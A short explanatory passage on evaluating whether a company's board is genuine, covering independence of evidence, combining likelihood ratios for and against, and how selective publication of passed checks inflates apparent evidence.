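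Evaluators can find signs that share a source by asking who would have to be lying or mistaken for each sign to be false. If one executive's lie or mistake could make them all false, they are close to a single sign. A traced incident, an exercise and an observed meeting are more independent because they rely on different records and people, though directors who perform well for evaluators could still make all three misleading.

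The same multiplication should include signs against the board. Two signs with a ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of one third leave the odds at 3 to 1. A company that decides which results to publish can hide the unfavorable sign. Suppose a genuine board passes each independent check 60% of the time and a ceremonial one 20%, so that each pass has a ratio of 3. An outsider who sees three passes might multiply their ratios to get 27. But if the company ran ten checks and published only three that it passed, a genuine board could do this 99% of the time and a ceremonial one 32%, so the true ratio for the three passes together is about 3. To prevent this, the evaluator and the company can agree on a list of checks before any begin and publish every result.
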